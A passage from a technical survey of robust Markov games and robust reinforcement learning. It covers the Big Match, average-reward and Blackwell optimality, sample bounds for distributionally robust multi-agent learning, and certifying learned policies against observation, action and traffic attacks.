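| Bottom | 0 now, and the same choice again next step | 1 now, and the same choice again next step |

The minimiser can hold the average payoff to 1/2 by playing Left and Right with equal probability. But no stationary policy guarantees the maximiser more than 0. If the maximiser plays Top with positive probability, the minimiser can play Right until the maximiser plays Top. If the maximiser never plays Top, the minimiser can always play Left. In 1968 David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed that the maximiser can guarantee almost 1/2 by using the history of play, choosing Top with a higher probability when the minimiser has played Left more often.

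Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a value in this sense. For any ε > 0, each player has a strategy that secures the value to within ε in every sufficiently long game. The value is also the limit of (1 − γ)V as γ approaches one. Without discounting, however, the players may not have stationary optimal strategies.

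Solving the Big Match with a discount factor close to one doesn't show how poorly the resulting policy can do on long-run average reward. For every γ below one, (1 − γ)V is exactly 1/2, and the optimal policy plays Top with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 0.09 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. *Beyond discounted returns* points out that each of these policies guarantees a long-run average of only 0.

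The same paper turns the Big Match into a single-agent problem with an s-rectangular set, where Nature's choice of model replaces the minimiser's mixed action. If Nature must keep one model, the agent can toss a coin at the start and play either Top or Bottom forever, which earns 1/2 against any model. This policy guarantees nothing if Nature can respond to the history. With discounting and a convex set, letting Nature change models did not reduce what the agent could guarantee. For closed and bounded (s,a)-rectangular sets, the same holds for the average reward, and some stationary deterministic policy is optimal.

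### Games with a fixed number of steps

A game with a fixed number of steps, H, needs no contraction, as in Zhou and Wei's model. In the uncertain running system without discounting, the values for one to four steps are 1, 1.60, 1.96 and 2.18. They are exact for those lengths, whether or not the sequence converges. (Here it does, to 2.50.)

The best action may depend on how many steps remain, so the algorithm has to keep H value functions instead of one. Grand-Clément describes an equivalent formulation in which each step has its own copy of the states. A stationary policy in the enlarged problem corresponds to a policy that depends on the step number in the original one.

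In the error bounds, H takes the place of 1/(1 − γ). Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each update has an error of at most δ:

| | Discounted game | H steps, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible value | 1/(1 − γ) | H |
| Error in the values, at most | δ/(1 − γ) | Hδ |
| Loss in the policy's guarantee, at most | 2γδ/(1 − γ)² | H(H − 1)δ |

The operator does not enlarge distances, so each of the H updates adds at most δ to the error. With k steps left, the maximiser chooses its action using values that may be wrong by up to (k − 1)δ, and so loses at most 2(k − 1)δ. Over all H steps, these losses add up to at most H(H − 1)δ. The two columns are similar because a discounted game can also be treated as a game that ends, but after a random number of steps that averages 1/(1 − γ).

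### Uncertainty in place of discounting

Uncertainty can itself make value iteration converge. In a contamination set, Nature chooses the next state with probability R, and it always chooses the one with the lowest value. Consider the span of u − v, meaning its largest value over states minus its smallest. If u − v lies between a and b in every state, the matrix entries for u and v differ by

γ(1 − R) Σ P₀(s′) [u(s′) − v(s′)] + γR [min u − min v]

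The sum is an average of u − v, so it lies between a and b. The last term is the same number, m, for every state and every pair of actions. The difference between entries therefore lies between γ(1 − R)a + m and γ(1 − R)b + m, and the values of the matrix games differ by an amount within the same limits. Hence

span(Tu − Tv) ≤ γ(1 − R) span(u − v)

If R is positive, this factor is below one even at γ = 1. Nature moves play towards the same state from every state, so the previous state matters less. The largest difference still shrinks only by a factor of γ, because T(v + c) = Tv + γc for any constant c.

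At γ = 1 the values may therefore grow without bound, but the differences between states' values converge. The amount each round adds to the values converges to g, so the equation for g and h has a solution in every game with such a set.

Total variation balls of radius ρ have the same property, with factor γ(1 − ρ), provided that Nature may move probability to any state. The earlier formula with a cap c writes the worst average as ρ min v plus a remainder that is monotone and rises by (1 − ρ)k when v rises by k, so the same argument applies. Kullback–Leibler balls do not have this property in general, because no model in such a ball allows a transition that the nominal model rules out. For example, two absorbing states with rewards 0 and 1 stay absorbing, so at γ = 1 the difference between their values grows by 1 each round.

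In the running system, contamination with R = 0.1 lowers the staying probabilities to 0.81 and 0.45. Without discounting, each round computes

new v(running) = 1 + 0.63 v(running)

and the value is 2.70, the same as with γ = 0.9 and no uncertainty. The two games agree because the failed state has the lowest value, zero. The term R min v then vanishes, and the factor 1 − R is left exactly where γ used to be.

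If the maximiser lost 1 per step while the system ran, running would be the worst state, and its value would be −2.70 with γ = 0.9 and no uncertainty. With R = 0.1 and γ = 1, Nature would keep the system running longer, with staying probabilities of 0.91 and 0.55, and the value would be −1/(1 − 0.73) ≈ −3.70. This assumes the failed state stays absorbing. If Nature could also restart a failed system, the losses would never end and would average 0.27 per step.

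That average can be found by solving an ordinary discounted game. Let w be the value function of the nominal game with discount factor 1 − R. Applying T to w at γ = 1 gives

Tw = w + R min w

so h = w and g = R min w solve the average-reward equation. In the example, the lowest value is −2.70 and g is −0.27. Nature sends play back to the worst state once every 1/R steps on average, so the long-run average is that of a game which keeps restarting there.

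A similar formula speeds up discounted games with contamination. If w now solves the nominal game with discount factor γ(1 − R), the robust value is

V = w + γR/(1 − γ) × min w

With γ = 0.99, R = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, computing w by value iteration and then applying this formula guarantees an error of at most 0.01 after 80 rounds. Ordinary value iteration needs 917 rounds for the same guarantee.

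But a solution to the average-reward equation may give little guidance on how to play. In the Big Match with contamination, Nature can move play to the absorbing state with reward 0 and keep it there. The robust average reward is then 0 whatever the maximiser does, so every policy is optimal.

### Equilibria for average rewards

Roch and Wang study average rewards when each player judges policies by its own worst model. They prove that a stationary robust Nash equilibrium exists if the uncertainty set is convex, compact and rectangular and the game satisfies one of two conditions:

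- *Irreducible.* Under every deterministic joint policy and every permitted model, play can get from any state to any other.
- *Weakly communicating.* Fix a permitted model and the other players' policies. Some states may be temporary, meaning that play eventually leaves them for good under every policy. Among the remaining states, the player must have a policy that can lead from any one to any other. The player's best-reply equation must also determine h up to a constant.

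The running system is not irreducible, because play never leaves the failed state. It is weakly communicating only if Nature cannot keep it running forever. With a radius of 0.1, Nature can keep it running forever when the actions match, because the probability that it stays running can then be 1.

As in the discounted case, the existence proof applies Kakutani's theorem to the players' best replies, but here no contraction guarantees uniqueness. For irreducible games, Roch and Wang instead compare two solutions, h and h′, of the equation for a fixed policy. They show that in every state, the difference x = h − h′ is at least its average over the next state under some permitted model. Where x is lowest, this is possible only if x is equally low in every state that can come next under that model. Play can reach all states from there, so x must be constant.

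They also give an example to show that games without such structure may have no stationary equilibrium. However, the example links Nature's choices for different action pairs, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular, and both players face the same worst model. With the example's payoffs, the game would have no equilibrium under discounting either. The Big Match is better evidence, because it has no stationary equilibrium for average rewards even when the uncertainty set contains just one model.

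Roch and Wang propose Robust Nash-Iteration to compute an equilibrium. Each round adds every player's reward to its worst-case average of h, finds a Nash equilibrium of the resulting one-step game in each state, and uses the equilibrium payoffs as the new h. The algorithm stops when each player's h changes by the same amount in every state. The convergence theorem assumes irreducibility, and its proof requires one-step equilibria of the kind Zhang and colleagues assumed for Q-learning, where each player gets its highest possible payoff or loses nothing when others deviate. The assumption as printed is too weak in the second case because it only rules out profitable deviations.

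The theorem also requires a stronger assumption than irreducibility. Its proof relies on the claim that an irreducible chain always shrinks the span in one step, which is false if play alternates between two states. Suppose the players have no choices and the rewards are 1 in one state and 0 in the other. If both values start at zero, their difference then alternates between 1 and 0, so the algorithm never stops. Averaging each update with the previous estimate fixes this example, giving the correct difference of 1/2 after one round. Contamination would also make the difference converge, but to a slightly different number.

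Another way to find an equilibrium is to solve a discounted game with γ close to one. Roch and Wang prove for irreducible games that if discounted equilibria converge as γ approaches one, their limit is an equilibrium for average rewards. They also show that one sufficiently large discount factor,

γ = 1 − ε/D

is enough for an approximate equilibrium. Here D has to bound the span of h for every policy. A policy's discounted value times 1 − γ then differs from its average reward by at most (1 − γ)D = ε. If no player can gain more than ε by deviating in the discounted game, none can gain more than 3ε in the average-reward game, because the approximation adds at most ε before the deviation and ε after it. With D = 20 and ε = 0.01, γ has to be 0.9995.

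The Big Match has no such D. If the maximiser plays Top with a small probability x, the game takes about 1/x steps to settle, so the span of h is unbounded over all policies. This is why its discounted solutions can be worthless for the long-run average.

Robust Nash-Iteration must solve a one-step equilibrium problem in every state, which is PPAD-hard in general. Roch and Wang's other algorithm, Robust TD Descent, avoids this by taking gradient steps on a measure that is zero only at an equilibrium. Its guarantee is weaker because it may end at a stationary point of a smoothed version of that measure, which need not be an equilibrium. In 30 random two-player games with two states and two actions per player, the largest gain from deviating fell towards zero over 600 iterations.

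### One policy for all discount factors near one

The average reward does not depend on what happens in any finite period. In the nominal running system, every policy earns an average of 0 because the system eventually fails, so good and bad defenders get the same average. Blackwell optimality is a stricter criterion that requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor γ above some γ₀ < 1. In the running system, mixing equally is Blackwell optimal because it is optimal at every γ.

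In *Beyond discounted returns*, Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille ask when one agent facing Nature has a policy that is best for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, the agent needs to consider only the finitely many stationary deterministic policies. Each policy's worst-case value traces a curve as γ changes. If any two curves cross only finitely often, such a policy exists.

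They prove this for every compact set that is definable, which roughly means that polynomials and exponentials are enough to describe it. The usual sets based on Lₚ distances, Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance are definable. When the set is definable, the worst-case values are definable functions of γ, which cannot oscillate infinitely often.

If the uncertainty set is convex and compact but not definable, the agent may have no Blackwell-optimal policy. The counterexample builds on a problem with a single action. Play starts in a state with reward 0, and Nature chooses the probability α of leaving it. If play leaves, it moves with probability at most 1 − α to a state that gives reward −1 forever, and otherwise to a state that gives reward 0 forever.

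A smaller α makes play more likely to end in the bad state, but it also delays the losses, so discounting reduces them more. The worst-case α is 0.24 at γ = 0.9 and 0.09 at γ = 0.99. The worst-case value times 1 − γ is −0.52 in the first case and −0.82 in the second, and it approaches −1 as γ approaches one. The average reward also approaches −1 as α approaches 0, but no model attains −1, because at α = 0 play never leaves the starting state and the average is 0.

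Suppose the agent has two actions with slightly different sets, whose boundaries cross infinitely often as α approaches 0. As γ rises, Nature's choice moves along these boundaries, and the better action keeps changing. Even so, for every compact (s,a)-rectangular set, some deterministic policy is nearly optimal, in the sense that its loss multiplied by 1 − γ tends to zero as γ approaches 1. The stationary deterministic policies with this property are exactly those that are optimal for the average reward.

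When the agent has to randomise, a Blackwell-optimal policy may not exist even for simple uncertainty sets. In an s-rectangular example from the same paper, the only optimal probability for one action is 1 − 1/(2γ), which is 0.444 at γ = 0.9 and 0.495 at γ = 0.99. A Blackwell-optimal policy may also not exist in two-player games with known probabilities, such as the Big Match and Renault's small game, where the optimal mixture changes with γ. If the players take turns, the maximiser again needs only finitely many deterministic policies, and the argument for definable rectangular sets still applies.

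Where a Blackwell-optimal policy does exist for a definable (s,a)-rectangular set, solving one discounted problem with a large enough γ will find it. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) gives an upper bound on the γ required, but *Beyond discounted returns* reports that the bound is too close to one for practical use, even in very simple problems. The later paper instead proves that three methods converge to the optimal average reward for one agent with a definable (s,a)-rectangular set:

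- solving a series of discounted problems with γ rising to one
- running value iteration at γ = 1 and dividing the result by the number of rounds
- running value iteration on rewards multiplied by 1 − γ, while raising γ slightly in each round

None of the proofs gives a rate of convergence, because there is no contraction from which to derive one. In tests on four kinds of problem with 20 states, the error after n rounds was usually proportional to 1/n. In a healthcare problem, the error of both value iteration methods fell more slowly, at roughly 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold took about a hundred times as many rounds.

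## 2023 to 2026: robust value iteration from data

Applying the robust operator requires a nominal model, but a learner often has only a record of past transitions and must estimate the operator from it before iterating. Between 2023 and 2026, several papers worked out how many transitions are enough. Most study undiscounted games with a fixed number of steps, H, and rewards between 0 and 1.

### Estimating the operator

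For each triple (s, a, b), the learner counts how often play moved to each next state and divides by the number of visits:

P̂(s′ | s, a, b) = N(s, a, b, s′) / N(s, a, b)

If a triple never occurs in the record, Li and colleagues give every next state the same probability. The learner then centres the uncertainty sets on P̂ and iterates backwards from the last step.

The resulting plug-in operator T̂ is the exact robust operator for a game that uses the estimated transition probabilities P̂ in place of the true ones. Because P̂ and every member of the uncertainty set around it are probability distributions, T̂ is monotone, and adding a constant c to the values adds γc to its output, where γ is the discount factor. Value iteration with T̂ therefore converges however poor the data, although bad estimates can lead it to the wrong values.

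Small changes in a model can also change an equilibrium completely. In the fishing game of *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, the fisherman loses his licence at equilibrium when a model parameter is 0.049, but is never punished when it is 0.051.

Part of the error is systematic. The worst average over a total variation ball is a maximum of linear functions of the nominal probabilities, so random errors in P̂ raise it on average. *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two equally likely next states, worth 0 and 1, and a radius of 1/2. Nature can move all the probability to the state worth 0, so the worst average is 0. An estimate from one transition is either 0 or 1/2, with equal probability, so it averages 1/4. With 100 transitions,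 the average overestimate is 0.02. The paper proves that for n transitions the average error is at most the span of the values divided by 2√n, regardless of the number of states.

### From one step's error to bounds at every step

To allow for estimation error, choose a number β for each triple such that, with high probability, the worst averages over the estimated set and the true set differ by at most β. The true set here is the one centred on the actual nominal model. (The radius has a different job, which is to cover the difference between the nominal model and the world where the policy will be used.)

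Take the shared worst case, where Nature sides with the minimiser. The learner runs two recursions, one that adds β to every matrix entry and one that subtracts it. Call their values v⁺ and v⁻. Both are zero after the last step. If v⁺ is at least the true value V at step h + 1, then for every triple at step h

estimated worst average of v⁺ + β ≥ true worst average of v⁺ ≥ true worst average of V

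The first inequality follows from the definition of β, and the second from monotonicity. Every matrix entry for v⁺ is therefore at least the corresponding entry for V, so v⁺ ≥ V at step h as well. By backward induction, this holds at every step. The same argument with the signs reversed gives v⁻ ≤ V.

Both recursions use T̂, which does not increase distances, so each step adds at most 2β to the difference between them. After H steps, the difference is at most 2Hβ. In a discounted game, the bound is 2γβ/(1 − γ).

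The induction also gives guarantees for policies. A maximiser who plays optimally in the matrix games for v⁻ is guaranteed at least v⁻, and a minimiser who plays optimally in the matrix games for v⁺ limits the maximiser to at most v⁺. If both play these policies, neither can gain more than v⁺ − v⁻ by deviating.

In the uncertain running system, suppose the learner tries each pair of actions 1,015 times. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, all four estimated staying probabilities are then within 0.05 of the truth with probability at least 95 per cent. Suppose the estimates are 0.89 and 0.91 for matching actions and 0.48 and 0.51 for differing ones. After Nature subtracts 0.1 from each, the matrix game has value 0.598. Subtracting the 0.05 allowance for error gives 0.548 for the lower recursion, and adding it gives 0.648 for the upper one. The true value,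 0.6, lies between them.

| Steps left | Lower bound | True value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 1.96 | 2.07 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 2.18 | 2.34 |

With many states, the allowance has to hold for a value function computed from the same data, whereas ordinary error bounds apply to a function fixed in advance. Li and colleagues therefore prove a bound that lets v depend on P̂. They also split the data in half and use the counts in one half to decide how many transitions to keep from the other. This removes the dependence between the number of visits and where they led.

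### The algorithm RTZ-VI-LCB

Li and colleagues study a fixed dataset of K episodes, recorded under policies that the learner did not choose. Each player has its own worst case. Their algorithm, RTZ-VI-LCB, works backwards with two recursions:

Q⁺(s, a, b) = min{ r(s, a, b) + inf Σ P(s′) v⁺(s′) + β, H }

Q⁻(s, a, b) = max{ r(s, a, b) + sup Σ P(s′) v⁻(s′) − β, 0 }

The infimum runs over the maximiser's estimated uncertainty set and the supremum over the minimiser's. In every state, the algorithm solves one matrix game with payoffs Q⁺ and another with payoffs Q⁻. It uses their values as v⁺ and v⁻ for the preceding step. It returns the maximiser's policy from the Q⁻ games and the minimiser's policy from the Q⁺ games.

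The term β, which the paper calls a penalty, is the larger of

√(C L Var(v)/N) and 2CHL/N

but never more than H. Here N is the number of visits to the triple, Var(v) is the variance of v over the next state under P̂, and L is log(KH/δ), where δ is the permitted probability of failure. The paper does not specify the constant C. The first term is small where the likely next states have similar values, so such triples need few visits. The second term protects against a handful of visits that happen to show too little variance. For a triple with no visits β is H, which makes Q⁺ equal to H and Q⁻ equal to 0.

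By the monotone induction, v⁺ is at least the best worst-case payoff that the maximiser could get against the returned minimiser. Similarly, v⁻ is at most the lowest worst-case payoff that the minimiser could concede to the returned maximiser. Both bounds are correct, but they apply to different games, because the first uses the worst model for the maximiser and the second uses the worst model for the minimiser. As the amount of data grows without limit, β tends to zero, and in the four-step running system v⁺ tends to 2.18 and v⁻ to 2.95. The lower estimate v⁻ is then above the upper estimate v⁺, so v⁻ is not a lower bound on what the maximiser can guarantee.

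### A gap of zero without an equilibrium

The theorem about RTZ-VI-LCB bounds the larger of two differences:

- the maximiser's best worst-case payoff against the returned minimiser, minus the lowest level to which any minimiser could hold it
- the highest worst-case cost that any maximiser could force on the minimiser, minus the cost that the returned maximiser forces

Li and colleagues call a pair an approximate robust Nash equilibrium when both differences are small. This definition is reasonable without uncertainty, because the differences add up to the total that the two players could gain by deviating. When each player has a separate worst case, however, neither difference compares a player's own worst-case payoff with what that player could get by deviating.

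A two-step game shows the problem. Only the second step gives a reward, and the minimiser's actions have no effect. The maximiser's Risky action leads with equal probability to a state with reward 1 or a state with reward 0. Its Safe action leads to a state with reward 0.5. Both players use total variation balls of radius 0.1.

| Maximiser's action | Maximiser's worst case | Minimiser's worst case |
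|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Safe | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The maximiser should play Safe. But RTZ-VI-LCB takes the maximiser's policy from the Q⁻ games, which use the right-hand column, so with unlimited data it returns Risky. Both differences are then zero, although switching to Safe would raise the maximiser's own worst case by 0.05.

The measure can also be large at a true equilibrium. In the payment game, Top and Left form a robust Nash equilibrium in which the maximiser's value is −1. Another minimiser policy could reduce that value to −2.33, so the first difference is 1.33.

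The paper remarks that robust zero-sum matrix games are PPAD-hard in general because the players may have different worst-case models. But each of the two matrix games that RTZ-VI-LCB solves has a single payoff table, so a linear program can solve it in polynomial time. If this always produced a robust Nash equilibrium, it would solve a PPAD-hard problem in polynomial time. For the shared worst case, using the infimum in both recursions repairs the algorithm, and the returned pair then has the guarantees derived above.

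The experiments use random games with 50 states, two actions per player and 100 steps, with results averaged over 100 random seeds. As the dataset grew, the performance gap fell from 3.17 to 0.082 for RTZ-VI-LCB and from 3.60 to 0.089 for P²M²PO, an algorithm that Jose Blanchet and coauthors published in 2023. In a separate fit, the gap shrank in proportion to the sample size to the power −0.49, close to the predicted −0.5.

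The theorem barely applies to these games, although they are small. If the data cover all 200 combinations of state and actions, it requires more than a trillion transitions, even with the unspecified constant set to one. The largest dataset in the comparison with P²M²PO has a billion transitions if the paper's logarithms are base 10, or about 8,100 if they are natural.

### How many transitions are enough

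The guarantees depend on how the learner gets its data. A simulator can supply a transition from any triple of a state and the two players' actions, while a fixed dataset may cover some triples poorly. An online learner can reach a state only by playing the game.

They also differ in the equilibrium they aim for, and many aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). In a CCE, a mediator draws a pair of actions and tells each player its part, and neither player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. In an ordinary zero-sum game, if the players drop the mediator and randomise independently with the same action probabilities, the result is a Nash equilibrium. This can fail when each player has its own worst case. In the payment game, choosing Top and Left or Bottom and Right with equal probability is a CCE. If both players instead randomise equally and independently, the maximiser's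 worst case is −2.25, but it would get −2 by always playing Top, so this is not a Nash equilibrium.

Four papers not yet compared here cover the remaining cases:

- Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use a simulator and contamination sets.
- Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, learn online with a separate count for every triple.
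- Zheng and Lin (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*, learn online and describe states and actions by d features.
- Zhou and Wei (October 2026) learn online with more general function approximation.

The table gives the number of transitions needed to reach an error of ε when the two players have A and B actions and the game has S states. It leaves out constants and logarithms. D is min(H, 1/radius), and C measures how badly a dataset covers the relevant triples.

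| Source | Data | Target | Uncertainty set | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and coauthors | Fixed dataset | Nash | Total variation | C H⁵S²AB/ε² |
| *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* | Simulator | Nash or CCE | Total variation | H³SAB D/ε² |
| Jiao and Li | Simulator | Nash or CCE | Contamination | H³S(A + B)D/ε² |
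| Li and colleagues | Fixed dataset | The two differences above | Total variation | C H⁵S(A + B)/ε² |
| Farhat and colleagues | Online | Nash or CCE | Total variation | H³SAB D/ε² |
| Zheng and Lin | Online, d features | CCE | Total variation on the features' distributions | d²H³D²/ε² |
| Zhou and Wei | Online, general functions | Robust value only | Several distances | None for an equilibrium |
| *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) | Simulator | CCE | Total variation | H⁵S max(A, B) D⁴/ε⁴ |

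The first row follows Li and colleagues. Other papers attribute different counts to the same work, with S² in one, S³ in another and S⁴ in a third after translation to the simulator setting. The row for Zheng and Lin gives the number of transitions after which the average regret falls to ε, converted from their regret bound.

The published sample bound for RTZ-VI-LCB is C H⁴S(A + B)/ε² times a factor meant to reflect the radius. That factor is the smaller of H and a sum of spans, one for each number of remaining steps from 0 to H − 1. Every span except the first is at least 1, so the factor lies between H − 1 and H. The bound therefore hardly depends on the radius, though the paper's lower bound, C H³S(A + B)D/ε², does. The improvement from AB to A + B depends on the data. If all triples are equally common, C can be as large as AB/(A + B), in which case the bound scales with AB again.

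Jiao and Li's method can reach a Nash equilibrium with A + B because the players' separate worst cases do not conflict under contamination sets. Nature's part adds the same amount, R min v, to every matrix entry. If both players use the same R, their worst-case values at any step add up to the same constant in every state, so each one-step game is zero-sum apart from a constant.

For total variation balls, the November 2026 paper removes the factor AB by letting each player learn from its own payoffs. In every round, the players draw actions from their current mixtures, and the simulator returns a batch of next states for that pair of actions. Each player computes its worst-case average from the batch and adjusts its mixture. The batch has to be large because a single transition gives a biased estimate, so the sample count grows with 1/ε⁴. According to the paper's comparison, the new bound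 is smaller when AB/max(A, B) exceeds H²D³/ε². With two players, H = D = 10 and ε = 1, each player would need more than 100,000 actions. The method is more useful with many players because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players.

All these counts measure the amount of data, not computing time. To find general Nash equilibria with separate worst cases, the algorithms assume a subroutine that solves a PPAD-hard problem in every state.

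### Why a larger radius can require less data

As in the games without discounting, taking the worst average over a total variation ball of radius ρ multiplies the span of the values by at most 1 − ρ. A reward adds at most 1, so if the span is d with k steps left, it is at most 1 + (1 − ρ)d with k + 1 steps left. Over H steps this gives

1 + (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ)² + … + (1 − ρ)ᴴ⁻¹ ≤ min(H, 1/ρ)

For H = 100 the spans are:

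| Radius | Largest possible span | min(H, 1/radius) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

Estimating an average takes fewer samples when the numbers lie in a narrow range. To keep the total error below ε, each of the H steps can contribute an error of about ε/H. If the values span a range of about D, this accuracy takes about H²D²/ε² transitions per triple, or H³SABD²/ε² for the HSAB triples over all steps. The published bounds are smaller by a factor of D because they use variances, which add up to about HD along an episode instead of HD².

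Less data is needed because the target is easier to estimate. At radius 1, Nature can choose any next state, so the continuation value is the same for all actions and the data add no information.

Kullback–Leibler balls need not shrink the span in this way. Farhat and colleagues' bound for these balls contains the factor exp(2H²), about 10⁸⁷ at H = 10, though they say that the smallest positive transition probability can replace the exponential. The bound also grows without limit as the radius goes to zero, even though the game without uncertainty is learnable, so it can't be tight near zero.

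### Learning while playing

An online learner sees only states that the nominal model reaches, but a total variation ball may let Nature move play to other states. Farhat and colleagues construct a game in which every algorithm's regret after K episodes is at least of order ρK min(H, AB), so average regret per episode does not shrink to zero. Zheng and Lin prove a similar result for games with features. A simulator avoids this problem because it lets the learner sample from any state.

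Both papers get around it by assuming that the worst state has a known value of zero. Farhat and colleagues require each player to have failure states that give it no reward and that play never leaves. The failed state of the running system meets this condition for the maximiser. The minimiser's reward on the same scale is 1 − r, so the system would also need a state in which the maximiser earns 1 forever, and it has none. With the shared worst case, the maximiser's failed state is enough.

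Their algorithm, MORNAVI, keeps upper and lower estimates like those above and plays an equilibrium of the upper ones, which draws play towards triples with few visits. (As printed, its bonus for total variation includes a term of order H²S/√N, which would add up to more than the stated regret. The result needs that term to fall as 1/N, as the second part of the RTZ-VI-LCB penalty does.)

### Low regret with an exploitable policy

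Zhou and Wei keep every candidate table of action values whose Bellman residual is small on fresh data, and plan with the one that promises the most from the initial state. Now and then one player plays a response to the other's policy, so that the data also cover deviations. They measure performance by the regret

Σ [ V − J(πₖ, νₖ) ]

where V is the robust value of the game, J is the shared worst-case payoff, and πₖ and νₖ are the policies in episode k. They warn that a low total does not show that the pair is close to a Nash equilibrium.

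If the maximiser always plays A in the four-step running system and the minimiser plays each action half the time, their worst-case payoff is 2.18. This equals the value of the game, so the regret is zero in every episode, even though the minimiser could reduce the payoff to 1.62 by switching to B. If both players always chose A, the payoff would be 2.95 and the regret −0.78 per episode, which could cancel real losses in other episodes.

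Farhat and colleagues measure regret by summing, over K episodes, the most that any player could gain by deviating. For Nash equilibria, these terms are never negative. If their average is ε, a policy pair drawn at random from the K episodes has an expected gap of ε, so a regret bound can be converted into the number of transitions given in the table. The pair from the last episode may have a larger gap than the average.

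For the shared payoff, Zhou and Wei give the quantity that a learner would have to bound instead:

max over π′ of J(π′, νₖ) − min over ν′ of J(πₖ, ν′)

It is 0.55 in the example with zero regret. Their experiments, which they describe as small-scale, illustrate the trade-off between a high return and a small gap of this kind.

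## 2020 to 2026: using convergence results to certify a learned policy

Papers on robust reinforcement learning often pair a theorem with an experiment. The theorem shows that a worst-case Bellman operator is a gamma-contraction, so exact updates in every state converge. The experiment uses neural networks trained with approximate updates at sampled states. The theorem gives no lower bound on the trained policy's return. Monotonicity can give one after training if a certain inequality holds in every state.

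### Attacks on observations

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who changes only what the policy sees. When the true state is s, the attacker can show the policy any state in a set B(s), such as all readings within a sensor's margin of error. For a fixed policy, the worst-case operator assigns each state s the lowest expected reward plus discounted next value that any observation in B(s) can produce. This operator is a contraction, so iterating it converges to the policy's value against the strongest attacker.

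The theorem does not extend to the search for a best policy. In a three-state example from the same paper, no policy is best from every starting state. A policy must respond the same way in every true state that the attacker can disguise as the same observation. This links the policy's choices across states, much as a non-rectangular uncertainty set links Nature's choices, so a change that helps in one state may hurt in another.

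The training method rests on a different result. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at an observation that the attacker can substitute for it. The attack can then lower the value of any state by at most

2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × D × (largest absolute reward)

and so the training penalises differences between these action probabilities. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front of D is 19,802. No policy can lose more than 100 in that case, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005. The training also replaces the largest difference over all states with a sum over sampled ones, which leaves D itself unknown.

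The experiments added the penalty to PPO, a standard algorithm for training policy networks, and tested the resulting controllers of simulated robots under attack. The critic attack uses a value network to choose false observations. The table gives average rewards per episode.

| Task and training | No attack | Critic attack | Strongest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,620 | 4,589 | 914 |
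| Walker2d, PPO with penalty | 4,912 | 5,019 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 5,271 | 5,495 | 884 |
| Humanoid, PPO with penalty | 6,624 | 6,587 | 6,074 |

The critic attack barely reduces the ordinary Walker2d controller's reward, but another attack reduces it by four fifths. An attack gives an upper bound on the controller's worst-case value but no lower bound, even when it fails to reduce the reward.

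For Atari games, Zhang, Chen and colleagues also computed the share of actions in recorded games that no permitted attack can change. This share was zero for one of their Pong agents, even though the agent kept the maximum score of 21 under a ten-step gradient attack. If every action in a game passed this test, no permitted attack could alter the game, because the attacker can affect play only by changing the policy's actions. If even one action fails, play may leave the recorded path and reach states that nobody has checked.

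### Attacks on actions, in traffic and on the dynamics

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the attacker add a disturbance to each action, with each component of the disturbance at most ε in size. They prove that worst-case evaluation of a fixed policy is a contraction and that their improvement step never lowers a policy's worst-case value in any state. Alternating evaluation and improvement leads to an optimal policy, provided both steps are exact.

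In the experiments, networks learn the values from sampled transitions. The search for the worst disturbance uses gradient steps and may stop at a local minimum above the global one, which would make the policy look more robust than it is. The policy update also gives a weight of 0.4 to 0.6 to the ordinary value without attacks, so the policy is trained toward a compromise rather than the optimum in the theorem.

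*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains one network to control a car and another to generate the paths of surrounding traffic. The second network is trained to lower the car's return while keeping its paths close to ordinary traffic. The convergence theorem assumes "exact inner optimization and policy improvement". In training, the second network generates several paths for each scene, and a formula scores them against the car's recent paths without simulating how the car would react.

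In a test with 12,800 full simulations, the formula ordered 80 per cent of pairs of paths correctly. The attacks it selected left the car with an average return of 29.9, compared with 27.6 for the attacks that the simulations selected, so the minimum is inexact even among the proposed paths. Training draws paths at random, favouring harmful ones, because always using the worst one produced weaker policies.

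Cars trained in this way had an average crash rate of 24.0 per cent across six learning algorithms and five kinds of test traffic, compared with 27.9 per cent with an earlier adversarial method and 32.0 per cent with recorded traffic alone. These averages are evidence of better driving, but they do not measure worst-case performance.

A second theorem in the paper does give a lower bound for real traffic. From the return against the trained attacker, it subtracts

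γ√2 / (1 − γ) × (largest value) × √(average divergence)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacker's paths and a model of ordinary traffic. At γ = 0.99, with rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.00005 already costs 99 of the 100 points that any policy could earn. The bound also needs real traffic to be close enough to the model. If the attacker never departed from the model, the deduction would be zero, however different real traffic was.

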